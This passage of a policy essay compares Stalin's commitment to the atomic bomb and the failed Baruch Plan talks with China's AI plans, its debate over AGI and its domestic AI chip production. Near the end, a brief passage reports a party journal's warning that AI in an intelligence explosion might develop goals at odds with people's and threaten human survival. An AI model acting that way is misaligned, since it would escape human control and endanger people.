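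The Soviet Union would have had to stop its program, reveal its ore deposits, admit foreign inspectors and accept punishment it could not veto. In return it would have received help with peaceful atomic energy and, at some unknown date, an end to the American monopoly. It might also have had some of the authority's plants on its territory. Baruch thought a country that seized such a plant could make a bomb within 12 months, so Moscow would not have been permanently helpless if the plan failed, but it would have been helpless during the early stages, when it had most reason to worry.

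Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped after the resource survey having given up very little. Baruch's speech called for a worldwide survey, which would have covered American supplies too, though Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as a survey of Soviet resources. The exchange would still have been unequal, because the United States already had bombs and so had less to fear from revealing its mines.

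Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, although several American critics thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council voted. His insistence made the plan harder for Moscow to accept and gained Washington little.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days later, Gromyko proposed putting disarmament before control. His draft convention would have immediately banned making, possessing or using atomic weapons, and required governments to destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. One committee would have organised the exchange of scientific information. Another would have monitored compliance under the Security Council, whose permanent members would have kept their veto. Each state would have punished violators under its own laws.

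Under the Soviet offer, the United States would have given up its existing bombs in exchange for a Soviet promise not to build any, which it could not check. Historians generally believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept, and made the offer for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American program.

Gromyko later defended the plan against the charge that it relied on states to police themselves. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but also that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Other delegates were unconvinced. In Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, recalls earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. A text of the commission's December report, in the Wilson Center archive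 (1946), similarly objects that a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it.

### What Stalin wanted from the talks

In his Wilson Center essay on the Baruch Plan, Holloway describes how Moscow's stated position became more flexible that autumn. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and two days later Stalin agreed.

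Holloway does not think patient negotiation might have brought the two sides together, though these cables could suggest it. A reasonable-looking alternative to the Baruch Plan helped Stalin deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly while he built his own bomb. Molotov made his suggestion because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting control. The inspection bodies he proposed would also have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The cables show that Stalin would accept inspection in a public proposal, but not that he would have let inspectors into a Soviet plutonium plant.

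Holloway ends his essay with a remark Gromyko made forty years later. Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have refused to abandon his bomb project, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. Gromyko knew the Soviet position at first hand, but this is a late recollection, published by his son. His point about Truman is important because it links Stalin's refusal to what he expected from the Americans. If Gromyko was right, Stalin did not believe that Washington would ever carry out the last step of its own plan.

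Zaidi and Dafoe draw on other histories, including Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, to describe Stalin as fully committed to the bomb after August 1945. He did not seem to fear its destructive power or an arms race, and he believed that he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He treated "scientific exchange" as a way to extract secrets. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that internal Soviet documents called the bomb "Problem Number One", which also suggests a strong commitment.

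### Why the talks would probably have failed anyway

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the talks. One cause was Stalin's resolve to build the bomb. Another was the difficulty of finding a sequence of steps that left neither side exposed while only one had bombs. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran.

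American reluctance was another cause. The United States was demobilising quickly, and many officials wanted the bomb to make up for the missing troops in Europe. According to Wu, the Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Groves thought the United States could give up the bomb only once there was a way to outlaw war and enforce the ban. Most officials also expected the monopoly to last for years, so they felt little urgency about an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

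They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Moscow accepted a junior position, the two powers were equal in arms, or both governments cared far more about the long-term danger. They cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

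If the failure of the talks was overdetermined, so that American reluctance or the problem of stages could have caused it without Stalin's help, it is poor evidence that he was immovable. The futility argument has to rest on other evidence, such as his orders, his spending and what the people around him remembered.

### What his refusal proves

That other evidence is strong, but Stalin's response to the American offers is of limited value because the offers came late, and even a less determined government might have refused them.

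The Soviet crash program had been running for almost ten months when Baruch presented his plan. Accepting it would have meant reversing a decision Stalin had already spent heavily to carry out. His answer in June 1946 is therefore weak evidence of what he would have said in 1944, when the project was still small.

The Baruch Plan would also have left the American monopoly in place for an indefinite period, and Stalin feared the pressure Washington could apply during that time. We could know whether he would have refused every offer only if he had replied to one that left him no weaker at any stage. Stimson's proposed freeze came closer to this than Baruch's plan, but Truman never sent it.

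Defenders of the usual view can reasonably reply that a better offer is hard to describe. Washington would not disarm without inspection, and Stalin had reasons to refuse it. Inspectors could help American bombers by finding Soviet atomic sites, and foreigners moving freely around the country might weaken the regime. He also distrusted whoever would send them. Skobeltsyn wrote in 1946 that an international control body would in reality probably be American, a remark Zaidi and Dafoe take from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. An offer with enough inspection to satisfy Washington would therefore have frightened Moscow.

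Even if the United States had immediately destroyed its bombs, as Gromyko demanded, its scientists and factories could have made more. If Stalin did not trust the United States, he would have had a reason to continue his own program in secret. This does not prove that no acceptable plan existed, but nobody at the time produced one, and the burden of proof is on those who think someone could have.

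### The case for an earlier approach

Bohr and Stimson hoped above all to change relations between the governments, which they expected to make the weapon easier to control. Martin Sherwin and McGeorge Bundy, later historians of American atomic policy, had some sympathy for the view that Washington should have tried a franker approach. The historical record gives this view some support.

An American approach to Stalin in 1944 would have come before Hiroshima, which turned a small Soviet project into a crash program. It would also have given away less than Roosevelt and Churchill feared, since Soviet agents were already reporting on the Manhattan Project. Stalin could see that his allies were building a powerful weapon and concealing it from him. When Truman finally mentioned it at Potsdam, he spoke vaguely, told Stalin little that was new, and passed up a chance to begin a discussion.

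Stimson's memorandum, by contrast, came too late to prevent the Soviet effort he feared. He suspected this, since he mentioned signs that the work might already have begun. He was right that distrust would make agreement harder. But he based his claim that trust would produce trust on his own long life, as he said himself, and had no particular evidence that it applied to Stalin. Bohr relied in part on his knowledge of Soviet scientists, who did not make Soviet policy.

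It is also uncertain whether a different president would have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt, had he lived, would probably have conducted atomic diplomacy differently from Truman. But Craig and Radchenko believe Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

### What a better approach could have changed

The evidence nearly rules out the possibility that an American offer could have stopped the Soviet bomb altogether while Stalin ruled and the United States had bombs or could quickly make them. Stalin wanted protection from American pressure, and no treaty on offer could provide it as reliably as his own bomb. An approach in 1944 might have met less resistance because less was at stake. But Stalin already had a bomb project, and he would have had to trust his allies to give up a weapon on which they were spending heavily.

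An American offer might have led to a slower or smaller arms race even if it could not have stopped the Soviet bomb, because a government can insist on having a bomb without insisting on thousands. The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Much of that growth followed from decisions made after the first Soviet test, including Truman's decision to develop a hydrogen bomb. Stalin was determined to end the American monopoly, but it is unclear from this how many weapons he would have wanted if American production had stopped in 1945. He seemed unconcerned about an arms race, which suggests that it would have been difficult to agree on limits with him. But nobody offered him a mutual freeze, and the two powers did agree on limits long after his death, when both had large arsenals.

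The most modest hope for an American offer, and perhaps the most realistic, was that it would reduce mistrust, though this is also the hardest to assess. A frank approach would not have settled the future of Poland or Germany, and Stalin might have taken it for a trick. But it could have removed one of his grievances, that his allies had kept the bomb from him. Stimson thought reducing mistrust was worth the risk of a somewhat earlier Soviet bomb. The offer probably would not have sped up the bomb much, since Stalin was going to build one anyway and his spies had already supplied the design.

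## What has Beijing committed itself to since 2017?

Stalin's decree of August 1945 had one goal, the atomic bomb. The Chinese government has published its plans for AI, which cover chips, factories, hospitals, courts and crop breeding. The plans leave little doubt that Beijing wants a strong AI industry that foreign suppliers cannot cripple. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is also determined to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work.

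### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and made it a matter of national strategy. It expected AI to strengthen national security, create a new source of economic growth and ease the strain of an ageing population. It also wanted AI to help with "maintaining social stability", partly by letting officials detect changes in public psychology promptly.

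The drafters were frank about China's position. They thought it led the world in voice and image recognition, but that it lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. They set goals for three dates:

| By | General goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
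| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and an ability to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and use, as its primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

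The sums are targets for the size of an industry, not for government spending. A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion in 2017. The 2030 target for related industries is ten times the target for AI itself, so the planners evidently expected most of the gain to come from other businesses using the technology.

The State Council meant to reach these targets with tax breaks for start-ups, access to public data, new research centres and programming lessons in schools. It planned one large state project on basic theory and shared technologies, and told existing national programs, including one for chips and software, to support AI. It also wanted civilian AI to move quickly into military command and equipment. The state and private investors were to provide the money, with the market "dominant", and companies were to choose the technical route.

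Self-reliance was less prominent in China's 2017 AI development plan than it later became. The plan listed chips among China's weaknesses, but it also encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign companies and invited foreign AI companies to open research centres in China.

The State Council warned that AI could cost jobs, invade privacy and harm social stability, and promised to keep it "safe, reliable, and controllable". Regulators would supervise both the design and the use of AI systems, and would be able to trace who was responsible for a failure. Self-driving cars and service robots would get safety rules first. China would also work with other countries on shared problems, including one translated as "robot alienation". Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The State Council did not single out catastrophic accidents or the loss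 of human control over advanced AI.

"Controllable" has more than one meaning in Chinese policy. In the passages on risk, it describes AI that people can supervise. Chinese leaders also use it, usually alongside a word for "autonomous", to describe technology whose supply no foreign government can cut off. A promise of controllable AI may therefore concern safety, self-reliance or both.

### How such a plan takes effect

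The State Council gave the job of coordination to a group of senior officials and set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry the plan forward, but it did not order anyone to build a particular machine. Other ministries then wrote their own plans. The industry ministry's plan, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), covered the years to 2020 and included concrete measures of progress.

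Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the large Chinese technology firms had invested heavily in AI long before officials set any targets. These firms, and the local governments that wanted to attract them, learned from the plan which work Beijing would favour.

China's five-year plans, which cover the whole economy, work in much the same way. They shape industrial priorities, public investment and what local governments do, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Charles Sun of Yale describes the incentives in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the latest plan. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by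 up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The AI developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Sun concludes that the state makes it cheapest for firms to do what it wants, rather than telling them which models to build.

This method can waste a lot of money. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the same DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the local grid could power them. Beijing now wants more say over where they are built.

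A target in a Chinese plan is weaker evidence of resolve than a decree that gives one project whatever it needs. But China's commitment is harder to reverse than a commitment to a single project, because many ministries, provinces and companies have a stake in it.

### Self-reliance and risk since 2025

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. It was the Politburo's first on the subject since 2018. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the state news agency's account as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). According to that account, Xi told his colleagues to concentrate on mastering core technologies "such as high-end microchips and foundational software". He wanted Chinese hardware and software that would work together and stay under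 Chinese control. He also invoked the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", the party's term for mobilising the whole country behind a technology, but he wanted companies to lead the work.

Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The 2017 plan had already mentioned early warning, so the main change was that the country's leader was now asking for it, in the same speech in which he spoke of winning superiority in AI.

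Four months later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to promote use of the technology. According to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target "penetration rate" for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) is more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered the age of the "intelligent economy". The State Council did not explain how officials should measure penetration, so a province could probably report success fairly easily.

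It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. In 2017 that job had gone to a group responsible for reforming science and technology. The change fits the greater emphasis on adoption. Ministries have since added detail. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, calls for 1,000 model enterprises.

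On self-reliance, AI Plus calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, the software for them and very large computing clusters. It also promotes open-source AI, which others may download and adapt. Jin and colleagues see open models partly as insurance, since Chinese developers can run and improve them without a foreign company's permission. On risk, the State Council repeated Xi's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and named technical faults: models whose workings nobody can inspect, false outputs and bias.

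The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, goes further on both subjects. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Triolo notes in the same forum that the previous plan came before the main American chip restrictions. The new plan treats chips, basic software, data and computing power as parts of one system that China must control. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. According to Janes, the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems.

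To make AI safer, planners want to manage risks throughout a system's life, register algorithms and assess their security. They also want research on interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs. But elsewhere in the plan they favour what the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, also writing for DigiChina, describes as "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete danger appears. That may work for deepfakes or misuse of data, which cause harm gradually and in public, but it would work poorly for a failure that left no time to react.

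### The dispute over general AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Superintelligence would far surpass people. Several American laboratories openly aim to build one or both, and some people in Washington assume that Beijing does too.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a shared race to AGI powerful but misleading, because China's strategy serves long-term development. The official targets support this, since AI Plus sets percentages and dates for the spread of devices and agents but none for building a general intelligence. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the new five-year plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier research. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials intent on AI that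 they can monitor and steer throughout the economy.

Some prominent Chinese figures outside the government agree with these priorities. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, and Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, have argued that China should care more about practical uses of AI than about AGI.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that Beijing wants AGI. The 2017 plan included research on general AI models and theory, and in 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. The city government adopted measures to promote general AI in 2023, and Shanghai started a program in April 2025. Jamestown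 argues that leaders see no conflict between AGI research and practical use, because adoption brings in money and political support while research secures technology that China controls.

There is good evidence of official funding for AGI research, but it is not enough to support Jamestown's claim that AGI is central to national strategy. Jamestown treats AI Plus as a sign that AGI has become a national goal, although the policy's numerical targets are for the use of agents and devices. Official interest in general models also does not show that leaders expect machines to equal people.

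Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the American sense or simply "general-purpose AI". A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* notes that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that, on one reading, "general-purpose" is the better translation. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), however, calls the 2026 plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

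Qian has the better argument about the 2026 text. It discusses general-purpose large models separately from 通用人工智能, so the second term presumably means something different. But the text only calls for China to "explore" ways of reaching 通用人工智能. The writer Johanna Costigan, who prefers the translation "general-purpose", notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's annual work report for 2026 left the subject out. She takes this to mean that Beijing regards it as a worthwhile long-term aim but does not want it to crowd out everything else.

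Xi has at least heard from someone who takes AGI seriously. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks that an AGI would have to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. Qian sees the influence of such scientists growing but calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested but not convinced that AGI is close and will decide everything.

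### What the companies are after

Some company founders are much more explicit about AGI than the government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said he hopes to create it. In 2025 he said the company was betting on three ways to get there: mathematics and programming, natural language, and models that handle images and other inputs as well as text. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

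Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reports both remarks. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu would be an exception.

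Founders have commercial reasons to talk this way. Qian mentions that Zhipu's chief executive described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The models that companies build are better evidence. For Moonshot, another leading developer, the main evidence is its Kimi K3 model. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-source model in the world by that measure. A second article in The Wire China cites Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as proof that Chinese laboratories have not given up on frontier AI.

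Chinese AI developers may also be closer to self-improving AI than their public statements suggest. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the developer MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian points out that neither organisation described this as recursive self-improvement, and warns against judging China's ambitions by how often its officials or companies use American terms.

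Chinese researchers also tend to imagine a different route to AGI. Many think AI has to learn by acting in the physical world, through robots, while American laboratories put more hope in AI that writes code and does research. This approach would use China's strength in manufacturing and make its shortage of chips matter less.

That shortage makes Beijing's motives hard to judge. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts planned AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. Chinese firms have less money and fewer advanced chips, so they compete on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical products, partly from necessity and partly because Beijing encourages it. An essay in American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state has sincerely concluded that most of the benefits will come from widespread use. Both explanations fit what Beijing has done so far,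 and both could be true. If China's chip supply improved greatly and Beijing still prioritized adoption, the American Affairs view would look stronger.

In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Two months earlier, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had found that Chinese policymakers largely considered AI powerful but governable. The article shows that a leading party publication takes superhuman AI seriously enough to warn against it,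 but it is not evidence that the party wants to build it.

### Signs of a crash program

Beijing has set deadlines for adopting AI, but it only wants China to explore general AI. The clearest sign of a crash program for frontier AI would be a deadline for a model with a specified ability, together with a body with the power to take whatever it needed from ministries and companies. The planning agency coordinates AI Plus, and the State Council has told each region to adapt the policy to local conditions. In the new five-year plan, Beijing even promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes and partners on state-funded projects, according to Ben Murphy of CSET in the DigiChina forum.

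China has too few advanced chips to satisfy everybody, so how it allocates them would help show whether it is running a crash program. In such a program, the government would take the best chips from commercial firms and give them to one laboratory or a small group. The government is currently trying to spread computing power, with cheaper access for small firms and a national network to direct work to underused data centres. Brookings reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. A government trying above all else to build the strongest possible model would have been more likely to buy every chip it could get.

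A commitment like the Soviet one would also direct money towards a single goal. Chinese bank lending to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Triolo in the DigiChina forum, but that total covers technology companies of every kind. Such a commitment might also lead top researchers to stop publishing and their employers to stop releasing models, but the trend has been towards openness. In July 2026, Xi called for more open-source development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

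Xi's appeal to national mobilisation and the promise of extraordinary measures could justify a crash program, and the very large computing clusters that planners are considering could serve one. So far these remain general powers and possibilities. Analysts on both sides of the AGI dispute have not reported such a program. Qian contrasts the bottom-up pursuit of AGI in China with a secret Manhattan Project. The Jamestown Foundation, which considers AGI central to Beijing's strategy, describes its pursuit as part of broader state planning and "not a quixotic moonshot".

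The Chinese government could be hiding a frontier AI program, as the Soviet government hid its bomb program. American analysts set aside the calcium shipments that pointed to the Soviet bomb, so a lack of reports does not prove that there is no such program. But a secret frontier program would need so many advanced chips that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would run short, and their customers would probably notice.

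## How far has China got in making its own AI chips?

By late 2026 Chinese companies could design AI chips good enough to run advanced models, manufacture them without EUV machines, and connect thousands of them into one system. Each chip was still several times weaker than the best American one, and China could make far fewer than it needed. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI. It uses Huawei, the telecommunications and phone company that leads Chinese AI chip design, as a stand-in for the whole industry.

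### Design

Designers decide what calculations a chip will perform and how to arrange its billions of tiny switches, called transistors. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) names Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend, and Cambricon as the leading Chinese firms and expects both to take more of the home market from Nvidia. At least nine Chinese firms have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

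Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind in design and manufacturing combined. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* ranks one version of the 950 above the H100, partly because of its performance with very short, four-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips of that generation do not handle natively. Epoch AI's comparison is probably more reliable because it uses eight-bit arithmetic, which both chips support. Nvidia's B300, a current chip, does almost seven times as much four-bit arithmetic as the 950.

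The gap used to be closing. An older Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that it had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The two comparisons use different kinds of arithmetic, so they do not form a clean trend. The earlier progress can also be discounted because the Chinese chip in that comparison, the Ascend 910C, was partly foreign. Investigators who took one apart found memory from South Korea and logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in Taiwan.

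RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei obtained about 3 million TSMC dies through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American restrictions. Together they could provide as much computing power as a million H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's total output in 2026. Huawei has been using up this stock, and its 950 chip depends much more on Chinese factories.

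### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's newer logic dies. It builds each chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, it coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a patterned mask, and etches the pattern into the material underneath. The narrowest lines it can print in one exposure have a width of about

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

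The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for closely packed lines. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, can get down to about 10 nm. The densest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need lines roughly 20 nm wide or less. (The "7 nm" is only the node's label, not a measurement.)

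SMIC gets round the limit by exposing the same layer several times. Suppose a layer needs a line every 40 nm, but one exposure can print a line only every 80 nm. The factory prints every other line, etches them, coats the wafer again, and uses another mask to print the lines in between. Finer patterns need three or four rounds. In a variant, the factory deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two lines of film in place of one printed line.

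Every round takes up time on expensive machines and adds coating, etching and cleaning, so a plant produces fewer wafers and each one costs more. The rounds must also line up to within a few nanometres, and each can introduce defects. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of chips survive each exposure and a chip has ten critical layers. About 90 percent of the chips would work with one exposure per layer, but only about 74 percent would with three.

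Large chips have the lowest yields, because a single flaw can ruin a die and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips were usable, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would be. This is probably why Huawei replaced the 910C's two 665-square-millimetre dies with two of about 400 square millimetres in the 950. On the same assumptions, the share of usable dies would rise from about 18 to 35 percent. A government can pay for low yields, much as Stalin paid for poor uranium ore, but making defective chips also uses up machine time that money cannot quickly replace.

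SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) compares China's 7 nm chips to those TSMC released in 2018. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and that 20,000 of those would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. If that is right, the shortage of Chinese AI chips in 2026 is due more to memory than to logic dies.

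### Chipmaking machines and the EUV prototype

Chinese toolmakers do best outside lithography. Naura, the largest, is testing its etching tools on a 7 nm line at SMIC, according to The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*, which summarises Reuters reporting. China also meets about half its demand for the machines that clean wafers and strip off the light-sensitive film. CSIS puts domestic firms' share of the Chinese chipmaking equipment market at 35 percent in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier, but thinks the gains probably came from plants making older kinds of chip.

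Lithography is much harder. In September 2025 SMIC began testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. *Semiconductors*, an industry profile by the German research institute MERICS, cautions that years often pass between testing such a machine and using it for volume production.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former engineers from the Dutch company ASML had built it with parts from older ASML models. The Chinese government wants to use the technology for mass production by 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. The Decoder adds that the engineers were struggling to reproduce the precision optics, which ASML gets from the German firm Carl Zeiss.

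Reuters compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which it resembles in its secrecy and importance to the state. But the Shenzhen team's task is closer to that of the Soviet physicists who copied the American design, because the team had ASML's machines to study, while the Americans of 1942 had no existing bomb to learn from. The prototype, which contains salvaged parts, shows that the team understands much of how an EUV machine works, but not that Chinese suppliers can make the parts.

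### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. That data comes from high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead the field, and American export controls keep their latest products out of China. CXMT is the largest Chinese producer. Epoch AI judges Chinese high-bandwidth memory to be two generations behind.

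High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the restrictions on memory took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out during the year. China's CXMT was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

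Huawei has adapted its chips to the memory it can get. The 950PR probably uses a slower kind that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei intends this chip for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, where memory speed matters less. The 950DT uses the faster, scarcer memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei designs the memory for both versions itself but has said little about how it is made.

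The better version, the 950DT, is scarce. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent and blamed the tight supply of components.

### Packaging and "folded" chips

Packaging joins logic dies and memory into one unit through thousands of tiny connections. China is relatively strong here because firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have spent decades assembling chips for foreign customers. The best machines for bonding dies together still come from abroad, mainly from Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, but American controls do not cover most of them.

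Huawei promises to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, due in 2027 and 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package. One faulty part can ruin an expensive package. TSMC is also enlarging the packages it makes for Nvidia.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. The company reports that this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. To calculate density, Huawei divides the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of a single layer, so the figure rises while the transistors themselves remain those of a 5 to 7 nm process. A stacked chip of this kind would use more power and cost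 more than a true 1.4 nm chip. The density figures are Huawei's own, and independent laboratories have not yet opened such chips to check them.

AI chips are also much harder to stack than phone chips, because they are larger and produce far more heat. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser layers of logic in 2028.

### Software and large systems

Software divides a task among thousands of chips and determines how much of their theoretical performance a developer gets. The world's leading AI laboratories have spent years helping to correct Nvidia's software, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The Straits Times reports that leading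 Chinese laboratories still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run them.

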